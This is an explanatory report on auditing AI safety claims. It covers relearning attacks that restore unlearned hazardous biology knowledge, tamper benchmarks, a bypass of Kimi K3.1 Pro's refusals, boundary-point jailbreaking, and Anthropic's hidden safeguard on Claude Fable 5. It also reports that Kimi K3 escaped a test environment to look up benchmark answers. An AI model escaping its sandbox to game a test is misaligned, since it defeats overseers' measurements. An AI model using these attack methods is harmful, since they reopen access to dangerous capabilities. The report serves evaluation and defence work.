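Prompts can carry information too. One published attack on unlearned models put 100 optimised tokens before each question and reached about 55 percent on WMDP-Bio. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, so 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each. Specifying each answer takes 2 bits, so specifying 55 percent of them takes about 1,430 bits, which the prompt could in principle hold. To test this in practice, the team trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it memorised them, then optimised a prompt on that model. The same prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. This suggests that the prompt carried some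 of the answers, though some of the rise could have come from drawing out what the original model already knew.

The result also depends on how the auditor determines the model's answer. With the published prompt attack, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when the team took the answer letter with the highest probability, but only 26.3 percent when the model had to write the answer out. Results after fine-tuning also varied with the measurement, especially for models unlearned with negative preference optimization. Accuracy returned when the team compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when it compared the probabilities of the answers' full text.

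*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the same conclusion. It examined what fine-tuned models had written and found that only 40 to 47 percent of the recovered answers looked genuine. In the others, the reasoning contradicted the answer or was incoherent. For models unlearned with Gradient Difference, the score on a general knowledge test also rose, which suggests that fine-tuning had repaired a damaged model more than it had uncovered biology knowledge. Gradient Difference also badly damaged the model in Che and colleagues' experiment, so the 93 percent recovered share there should be doubted for the same reason.

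The objection is weaker against Che and colleagues' result. They fine-tuned on passages from papers, not on test questions, so their models had less chance to pick up patterns in the questions. One update on 64 passages of harmless biology is also very little teaching to explain a gain of 25 points. When the team tampered with the original model, its score rose by only 1 point, although a model that already knows the material has less left to learn. The objection is much stronger against the size of the recovery, because WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test and a model that picks the right letter may not be able to explain the answer.

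### Testing on facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test of whether retraining recovers knowledge or teaches it anew. They make a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't tell a model the year of another, so if the model gets the held-out facts right, it must have already had them before retraining.

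The retraining works because unlearning tends to give a model a general habit of not answering certain kinds of questions. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a short essay about the paper, Roger says the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which won't help if the facts are gone.

In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger used three methods to unlearn facts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: RMU, Gradient Difference, and training on wrong answers. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, and they came from three sets: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a general knowledge benchmark, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by suppressing one format. They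 retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157.

Retraining recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy in every case. This figure isn't comparable with the recovered shares in the table, because Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent both before and after retraining, and the unlearned model goes from 25 to 62 percent. Their recovery rate would be 62 ÷ 70, or 89 percent, while the recovered share would be 37 ÷ 45, or 82 percent. On their measure, a model that guessed every answer would still get 25 ÷ 70, or 36 percent. Even allowing for that, 88 percent means that most of the knowledge came back.

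Deeb and Roger tested the method on a model that had never learned the facts in question and on one that they knew still contained them after unlearning. For the first test, they made up a list of names and birth years, which no model could have seen, and trained an ordinary model on most of them. Its accuracy on the rest never rose above 31.2 percent, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about the held-out people. For the second test, they taught the birth years to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

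When a model was taught the birth years by fine-tuning and then made to unlearn them, retraining often failed to bring them back, with recovery rates below 35 percent for two of the three unlearning methods. Facts from a recent round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Because models usually learn hazardous biology in pretraining, an auditor should be wary if a developer's evidence for its unlearning method comes from facts that the developer had just taught the model.

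*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports the comparison that comes closest to settling the matter, and it used image classifiers. Fine-tuning brought back what the classifiers had supposedly unlearned, but a classifier trained from scratch without the data stayed at 50 percent accuracy on it after the same fine-tuning. Few developers of large language models could afford to train such a comparison model for an audit.

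Deeb and Roger's test can miss knowledge if an unlearning method has hidden each fact separately in a different part of the model. It also works only for facts. To test whether a developer had removed a skill such as coding, an auditor would have to divide the skill into parts that don't help with one another, and nobody knows how to do that. Many of the capabilities that worry auditors, such as carrying out a cyberattack, are closer to skills than to facts.

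### Newer methods and stronger attacks

If common unlearning methods hide knowledge, finding out how they do so might help researchers design better ones. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron pushed a model towards or away from an answer before and after unlearning. The neurons that had supported the answer mostly still did, but other neurons now pushed against it, and further training could easily disrupt them. The team added a penalty that stops these opposing neurons from forming. They tested it on facts about celebrities. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was unlearned with the penalty, retraining it on a tenth of the unlearned facts raised accuracy on the others from zero to about 15 percent, compared with 53 percent for RMU. However, accuracy reached 29 percent when a similar-sized Qwen model was retrained on three-tenths of the facts.

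Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a more mathematical explanation. A model's internal vectors vary a great deal along a few directions, which capture features that many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the model along the few dominant directions. Under simplifying assumptions, the team derives how much of the change along a given direction an attacker will have reversed after T steps of retraining:

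share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If an attacker trains long enough to reverse 95 percent of the change along a dominant direction, c·σ²·T is about 3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, c·σ²·T is about 0.03, so the same training reverses only about 3 percent of the change. Ordinary unlearning therefore has most of its effect along the high-variance directions, where an attacker can undo it fastest.

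Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant directions from the calculation so that unlearning would mainly affect the minor ones. They tested the result with Deeb and Roger's held-out facts method on a newer Llama model, which originally scored 64 percent on their selection of WMDP-Bio questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered share | General knowledge (originally 65.1%) |
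|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 45.5% |
| Earlier robust method | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% | 64.8% |
| Same, with dominant directions removed | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% | 64.5% |

These results are much better than TAR's because the model stays resistant and still works. Most of the improvement over RMU comes from the earlier method, which combines MLP Breaking and CIR. Xiao and colleagues then halved what remained, and they found similar benefits in two other model families. But the outcome depends on the settings. When they removed only two directions instead of eight, retraining raised the score from 20.3 to 36.7 percent.

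Xiao and colleagues left several ways of recovering the knowledge untested, including jailbreak prompts and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and can revive unlearned knowledge by accident. They also tested their own defence. A review by Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best survive for several hundred.

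Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, try to fix this by attacking every model in the same ways. They put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack to find the most damaging. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. Qwen3-8B's general knowledge score, for example, fell from 59 to 18 percent when the team maximized harmful answers without the limit.

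All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Five were versions of Llama 3 with published defences, and these mostly did no better. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it had again severely damaged the model, which scored about 18 percent on general knowledge, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version.

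TamperBench also shows how much a claim of resistance depends on the assumed attacker. The team tuned one defence, Booster, against a weak attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2 percent harmful data. This cut the harmfulness score after the attack on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of either defence the team tuned kept the score below 0.82.

These results concern refusals, however, not unlearned knowledge. Hossain and colleagues say their tools could also test methods meant to keep knowledge out of a model, but they haven't tried this yet, and most of their models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. So the best new unlearning methods haven't been tested against the most systematic attacks. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed research through mid-2026 and found that none of the families of methods they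 reviewed makes a model equivalent to one that never saw the data. They conclude that the standard benchmarks, including WMDP, can measure whether a model has stopped expressing knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Reading a low score on an unlearned model

An auditor who has only prompted an unlearned model can report that ordinary users are unlikely to get much hazardous biology out of it, but not that the knowledge is gone.

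If a developer has used a weaker unlearning method such as RMU or ELM and offers no fine-tuning results, experience with those methods gives the auditor positive reason to think that most of the knowledge is still there. For an open-weight model, it seems fair to assume that an attacker can restore roughly the original multiple-choice score, and to set precautions accordingly. The developer can rebut that assumption by letting someone fine-tune the model and showing that little of the knowledge returns. For a closed model, the same assumption would overstate what users can do today, but not what someone who stole the weights could do.

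Whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it matters more for the developer's credibility than for the precautions. If an attacker can raise a published model's score from 26 to 66 percent with a few dozen training steps on harmless papers, the model is dangerous to publish either way. But a developer who says that it removed the knowledge is making a claim about the model before the attack. To reject that claim, an auditor needs to test the model on facts left out of the retraining data and check that the same retraining doesn't help a model that never knew them. The auditor should also ask for written answers, not just multiple-choice letters.

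When fine-tuning brings back little, the strength of that finding depends on how thorough the attempt was. A useful report would include how many steps the auditor ran, what data they used, how many settings they tried, and whether the model could still write properly. A result like Xiao and colleagues' 9 percent would be real evidence in the developer's favour, especially if an outside team had produced it.

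The auditor also needs to know how the model scored before unlearning. Suppose an unlearned model scores 27 percent, and fine-tuning raises it to 45 percent. If the original model scored 48 percent, fine-tuning has recovered 86 percent of the lost accuracy, and the unlearning has largely failed. If the original scored 70 percent, fine-tuning has recovered only 42 percent of the loss, and either the unlearning removed much of the knowledge or the auditor hasn't tried hard enough to recover it. Without the pre-suppression checkpoint, or at least a trustworthy record of its score, the auditor has to estimate the original score from similar models.

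## Leaving hazardous material out of training

When fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score, an auditor needs to know how quickly a model that had never learned the material would improve with the same fine-tuning. Few such models exist, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several in *Deep Ignorance*, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models differ mainly in how much text about hazardous biology the team removed from the training data.

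### A filter in two stages

The first stage of the filter checked each document for key terms, which the team had a language model extract from the 24,453 biology documents that WMDP provides as material for models to unlearn. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. The rest went to the second stage, a small text classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

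The classifier read only the flagged documents, so it used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

The strictest filter left out the classifier and discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96 percent. Every model, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens. A company can therefore filter cheaply, but it has to pay for a second training run to find out exactly what its filter achieved.

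The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore used two stricter tests. The first dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

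Auditors should also consider the longest-answer trick when they interpret the unlearning results. A model whose score on the full test rises from 25 to 46 percent during fine-tuning may have learned only to prefer long answers. In Che and colleagues' experiment, seven of the eight unlearned models reached between 57 and 71 percent, so the trick can't explain their whole recovery.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that Che and colleagues tested under the name Representation Rerouting. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

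### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same WMDP biology documents. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two processors. Few earlier attacks on language models were nearly as extensive, but the filtered models were substantially resistant. The team estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training.

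The team then repeated the attack with ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the text had little to do with the subject.

One kind of attack, which directly altered the filtered models' internal signals, worked surprisingly well at raising multiple-choice scores but did not raise cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack worked through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An auditor who used only multiple-choice questions could mistake the higher scores for evidence of hidden knowledge.

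### Speed of recovery as a test

Che and colleagues undid most unlearning within 16 training steps, whereas the filtered models withstood thousands. The most likely explanation is that the unlearned models still had the knowledge and the filtered models had to learn it. A small change to the weights may be enough to restore access to stored facts, but a model can learn missing facts only if the new training text contains them, and a few dozen passages can't contain the answers to a thousand questions.

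The two experiments differ in ways that weaken the comparison. The amount of training in a step depends on how much text the model reads before each update. If each of the 16 steps used 64 passages, as Che and colleagues' one-step attack did, the unlearned models read about 1,000 passages. The filtered models read about 160,000 blocks of text, so the gap would be roughly 150-fold instead of 600-fold. It would be narrower still if the unlearned models had a higher learning rate, which makes each update change the weights more.

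The models also differed in strength. Che and colleagues' Llama model scored 70 percent on WMDP-Bio before unlearning, while O'Brien's unfiltered model scored 50 percent. Stronger models usually learn more from each document, so a model as strong as Llama with the same material filtered out might have caught up in far fewer than 10,000 steps. Model strength probably doesn't explain the whole difference between tens of steps and thousands, but that difference doesn't give auditors a universal cut-off. Recovery in 500 steps might mean hidden knowledge in a small model but fast learning in a large one.

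The comparison with circuit breaking is more reliable because the models shared an architecture and a training recipe, and the team attacked and tested them in the same way. The Wikipedia result is especially useful to an auditor because general articles can teach a model very little about dangerous viruses. If a model's score jumps after training on such articles, most of the knowledge was probably there already. The auditor can draw that conclusion without deciding how many training steps are too few to teach the knowledge.

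A sensible test would therefore start with unrelated text and move on to hazardous text, recording the score throughout. If a filter missed some documents, the score might rise quickly as the model recovered what it had learned from them, then slowly as it learned the rest. The final score alone would not show how much was recovered and how much was newly learned. It would also help to run the same attack on a model of similar size that is known to lack the material, such as the ones O'Brien and colleagues released.

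Even a slow rise in scores doesn't prove that a model has learned any biology. In a separate experiment, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the WMDP documents to contain false information. They hoped training on these documents would further suppress knowledge of the subject, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, and the team thinks these documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

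### What filtering leaves possible

These results come from small models that the team trained only until the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. The team did not train them as chatbots or agents, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, so the results don't show whether a filtered frontier model could plan and carry out laboratory work. Other results on filtering are mixed, and the implementation tried on gpt-oss had no useful effect.

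A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

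O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a paper containing hazardous information could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is fair for a single fact in one abstract, but less reassuring for an agent that can search for dozens of papers and work out how they fit together. An auditor should test a filtered model both with and without search tools, because a low score without them is weak evidence of what the model could do with them.

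For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. The developer could leave the knowledge out of the weights and give trusted researchers access to a separate database. Other users would get the same model without the database.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering suits a subject like virology, where much of the knowledge is in documents that a word list can find. Hacking is harder to filter out because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing software.

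Moonshot AI ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Most of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. As the training grew, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking.

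Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data, which a model sees between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of what any AI model can do in cyberattacks.

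To measure the effect, Moonshot compared two builds made with the same recipe, one with the security material and one without. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's in-house test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must then write a working exploit, run its own code in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. It gets three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or tokens.

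*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports four scores. The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

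All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, although 42 or 63 would also fit. If there are 21, the filter's entire apparent effect is a difference of two tasks. The two builds of K3.1 Pro would have failed six times in total, and if those failures had been split between them at random, the builds would have differed by at least two tasks about two-thirds of the time. Moonshot's comparison is therefore weak evidence that the filter had any effect. The improvement from Kimi K3 to the released model, from 7 tasks to 17, is much too large to attribute to chance.

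The test could also understate a real effect, because a model needs only one success in three attempts to pass a task. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the unfiltered build would succeed on about 54 percent of single attempts and the released model on about 43 percent. The gap would be 12 points before rounding, compared with 9.5 in the published scores.

### What the two scores tell an outsider

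The first conclusion is that the released model can write working exploits for real software, at least when someone points it to the flaw. An auditor doesn't have to presume this capability, because Moonshot has reported it and a company that wants to appear cautious has little reason to exaggerate such a score.

Second, the filter did not remove most of the new skill. If the scores are taken at face value, the unfiltered build gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. If Moonshot had announced only that it had removed hacking data, readers could easily have assumed that the model was now bad at hacking. Publishing only the score of 81 percent would have corrected that mistake, but readers still wouldn't have known how much difference the filter made.

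The figures also fit Moonshot's stated aim. The unfiltered build would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, and the released model scores just below DeepSeek's. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is a reasonable argument about how much the release adds to what attackers already have. But trailing other models doesn't make K3.1 Pro itself less capable, and the same argument would justify releasing ever stronger open models as competitors improve.

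Someone planning precautions can use 90.5 percent as a guide to what an attacker might recover by training the released model on security tasks. The attacker might exceed that figure by using more specialised data than Moonshot's unfiltered build was trained on.

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't use it to check any of this. They can't see whether the tasks are typical, or whether a model sometimes found the hidden string without writing the exploit. The second possibility matters because Constantin reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

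Moonshot's silence on fine-tuning matters more. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the skills the company tried to weaken. The results for O'Brien's filtered models are a poor guide, because those models were never trained on most of the hazardous material. K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and was then trained extensively on general coding. An attacker would be adding a speciality to a model that already programs very well, which may take far less training than teaching biology to a model that has learned none.

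### Outside tests of the released model

Neither of the two available sets of outside results measures the filter's effect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated K3.1 Pro when it launched. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model scored 64 percent on the firm's Cyber Index, up from 41 percent for Kimi K3, and 95 percent on a second security test, up from 58 percent. These results support Moonshot's account of a large improvement. But the firm did not have the unfiltered build, so it could not tell how much larger the improvement would have been without the filter.

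The Cyber Index also measures something different from Moonshot's test. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed it to show how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, which is defensive work. K3.1 Pro beat a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on the index, 64 to 57 percent, but scored below DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's exploit test. Either the filter weakened attack skills more than defensive ones, as Moonshot would want, or the ranking depends on the tasks. One more test of both builds could help decide between these explanations, but only Moonshot can run it.

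Anyone has been able to download the weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since 4 November. Five days later, FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test of the model's refusals. The model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with a simple bypass it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent. The refusals offer little protection against someone who wants the model's hacking skills, so the filter is the more durable safeguard, to the extent that it removed hazardous material.

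UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July, but neither appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. No one seems to have reported fine-tuning the new model to restore its hacking skills, either. Cost may be one reason. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, and fine-tuning needs considerably more memory. A well-funded attacker could afford it, but most academic groups could not.

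### One build or two

Moonshot had an unfiltered version to compare with its release, but many developers who filter their training data will not have one. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a filtered model that scores 30 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge. Alder trained only that model, while Birch also trained an otherwise identical model without filtering, which scores 70 percent.

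If a rule presumed dangerous capability whenever a developer had no stronger version to show, it would penalise Alder for filtering. To satisfy the auditor, Alder would have to pay for a second training run and create a model with the knowledge it had tried to avoid. Someone might then steal that model.

Having something to hide is a weak reason to hold Birch to the stricter rule, because its twin reveals less about the released model than a checkpoint from before unlearning would. The checkpoint is an earlier state of the same model, while the twin is a separate model. The twin's 70 percent shows how much knowledge the filter kept out, and none of that knowledge passed into the released model unless Birch trained that model on the twin's answers.

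If Birch refuses to show the twin, the auditor loses a measure of how well the filter worked and a guide to what an attacker might add. But the refusal is only weak evidence that the released model has hidden knowledge. The twin also poses its own risk, especially if Birch uses it in-house or stores it carelessly, so an auditor should assess it as a second model.

Moonshot's case is less clear-cut because both of its builds came from Kimi K3 and share whatever K3 had learned. K3's weights are already public, so auditors can test it to see some of what the builds inherited. Testing the unfiltered build would also show what the later security training added.

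Treating Alder leniently is also risky, because any developer can say it filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An auditor should not excuse a developer from further questions just because a model's documentation says its data was filtered.

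Alder can provide other evidence. It should be able to show the auditor the filter's rules, the amount of text removed and a sample of the text kept, so that the auditor can estimate how much the filter missed. It could also train a small pair of models, one with the filter and one without, as O'Brien and colleagues did, for a fraction of the cost of a full-sized twin. A filter that works for the small pair might still fail at full size, because a larger model may learn more from the documents the filter misses.

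The auditor should also be able to run the fine-tuning test on the released model, which Alder can allow as easily as Birch can. If Alder refuses both to share its records and to allow the test, it is withholding evidence it could provide, and the auditor has more reason to assume the capability is present.

Auditors should avoid penalizing developers for making the comparison. If they counted the 90.5 percent against Moonshot while judging a competitor only on the model it released, companies would learn to stop training second builds or not to disclose them. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures, but that credit shouldn't lower the model's risk rating. The released model solved 81 percent of the exploit tasks, and it needs precautions appropriate to that score.

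## Claude Fable 5 and its hidden safeguard

Moonshot tried to keep hacking skills out of its model. Anthropic left the dangerous skills in Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and added safeguards to control who could use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and testing report published with the model, describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version. Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it.

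### Two days in June

Anthropic's launch post listed three subjects covered by the new safeguards: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request on one of these subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user.

The system card also described a fourth safeguard, which the launch post left out. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or fine-tuning a small part of it. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the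 following day, quotes it in full. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

AI researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) collected some of the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

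On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests about frontier development would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card the next day.

### What each design does to a test

Testers could measure the effect of the visible safeguards because they could find out which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several did so. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, which dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Mythos 5 scored 94.1 percent in Anthropic's test, so the lower score reflects Fable 5's refusals and not a lack of scientific knowledge.

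Testers could also leave out the affected tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the safeguards interrupted Fable 5 on about 35 percent of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6 percent on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The first figure is the better measure of Fable 5's ability, although it covers only the kinds of task that did not trigger the classifiers.

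Even visible fallbacks took some work to find. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Scores that combine the two models can also change when Fable 5 does not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August, describes flagged requests going to a newer model, Opus 5.

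An outsider who knows how often a model fell back can estimate how much the fallbacks lowered its score. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88 percent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 percent for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of trials. If the two versions did equally well in the other trials, the fallbacks lowered the score in the affected trials by about 18 points (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the whole test. The classifiers may have flagged tasks where the stronger model had an unusually large advantage, or changing models partway through may have hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

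If a safeguard is hidden, an auditor can't correct for it by setting aside the tasks it affected. Suppose an auditor gives a model 50 equally difficult tasks in building training systems, and the model would normally complete 60 percent of them. A safeguard affects 20 of the tasks and halves the model's success rate on those. On average, the model completes 18 of the 30 unaffected tasks and 6 of the 20 affected ones, or 48 percent overall. If the auditor can see which tasks the safeguard affected, they can exclude those and report 60 percent. If not, they will report 48 percent and count the withheld answers as things the model can't do.

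Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent of traffic is a poor guide to how often the safeguard would affect an audit, because auditors don't send ordinary traffic. Anthropic's visible safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions overall, but the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 milestones, while Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. If Opus 4.8 had taken over without notice, an auditor might have concluded that Fable 5's underlying model was about half as capable as it was. An audit of AI research skills could likewise consist mostly of requests that the hidden safeguard was designed to catch.

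Anthropic's safeguard responded to the subject of a request rather than to signs of a test, unlike the defeat devices that some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. An auditor testing the model on that subject would still have got a misleading result.

### What the official evaluators tested

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early copy of Mythos 5 for its ability to automate AI research, which is close to the work the hidden safeguard covered. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

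Anthropic does not state outright in the system card whether the hidden safeguard was off during these tests. It probably was, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the version "without safeguards" and uses it to show the model's underlying capabilities. METR's results are also consistent with this. But in the launch post Anthropic says only that Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted "in some areas", and elsewhere in the card it mentions running early prototypes of the hidden safeguard on Mythos 5. The version's name therefore doesn't settle the question, which Anthropic could have answered with one more sentence in the card.

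If the safeguard was off, it did not affect the main outside evidence about Mythos 5's ability to do AI research, and it could mislead only independent researchers who had just Fable 5. If it was on, METR's results are a lower bound, and the safeguard might have caused some of the failures METR saw. The model misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

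AISI tested cyber capability on early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and tried to break the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. This is a sensible way to keep tests of capability separate from tests of safeguards. AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 would help with AI safety research, and found partial refusals in 7.2 percent of cases, compared with 14.6 to 18.1 percent for three earlier Claude models. But counting refusals can't detect a hidden safeguard, because a deliberately weakened answer still looks like help. Evaluators without employee-level access must rely on the developer to tell them which safeguards are running.

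### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long commentary on the system card, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so Anthropic would have needed more time to make one robust. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that evasion would become easier and that the classifiers would flag more harmless requests while it improved them.

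The concern about probing is well founded. Boundary-point jailbreaking, an automated technique that AISI described in February, improves a prompt step by step according to whether the classifier flagged the previous attempt. A notice that the model has changed gives an attacker that information. Slightly worse code hides it from the attacker, but also from an auditor with the same access.

Safeguards also produce false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later re-released it with a stricter cyber classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that its score on a software engineering test had dropped by about 10 points, to 54.8 percent. Mercor, an outside tester, could connect the drop to the new classifier, but if Anthropic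 had hidden the change, the model would have seemed worse at programming.

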